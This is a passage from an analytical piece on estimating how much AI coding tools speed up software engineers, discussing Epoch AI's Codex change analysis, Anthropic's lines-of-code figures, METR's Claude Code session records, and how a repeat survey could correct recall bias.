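The direction is well supported by finished code, as well as by the survey and the returning developers. The research group Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes made to the code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. A small but growing share of contributors' days produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. These estimates don't depend on anyone's memory, but they could still drift if AI tools make code longer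 and the models overestimate how long the longer code would take to write.

The growth rate is much less certain. The figure of 1.54 is correct only if the overstatement was the same in both years, and there are good reasons to think the overstatement could have grown or shrunk.

The level of the gain is the weakest part of this evidence. Lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic were eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. METR (2026) also examined records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, from January 2026 and estimated that the tool made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit. None of these sources can give a forecaster the level needed to calculate,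 for example, how soon AI research will double in speed.

### Asking the same people again

METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants. The most useful addition would be to ask them in 2027 about March 2026 as well as the present, so that their memories could be compared with their original answers. Suppose their median answer for March 2026 falls from 2 to 1.6. If memories of 2025 had shrunk by the same proportion, people would have answered 1.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.63, in March 2025, and the rise over the following year would be a factor of 1.23 instead of 1.54. As with any then-test, a lower recalled figure could also mean that people had changed their minds about how long unaided work takes.

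METR could also compare the forecast of 2.5 for 2027 with what people report that year. A large miss would be a reason to distrust the respondents' forecasts, but a close match would be harder to interpret, because people who remember their prediction may repeat it. Some respondents will drop out, especially since many found the questionnaire tiring, and those who stay will probably have read about METR's results. A refreshment sample, recruited in the same way as the original one, would show whether returning respondents answer differently from new ones.

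Repeating the questions can't reveal an overstatement that grows in everyone's answers at once. To detect that, METR would have to measure the gains of some respondents in each wave, as Hayes and colleagues did for body weight with a measured subsample. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade developers to work without AI for a few days. It would also need roughly a thousand tasks per wave to halve the margin of error in the 2025 experiment, which was about 18 points on either side with 246 tasks.
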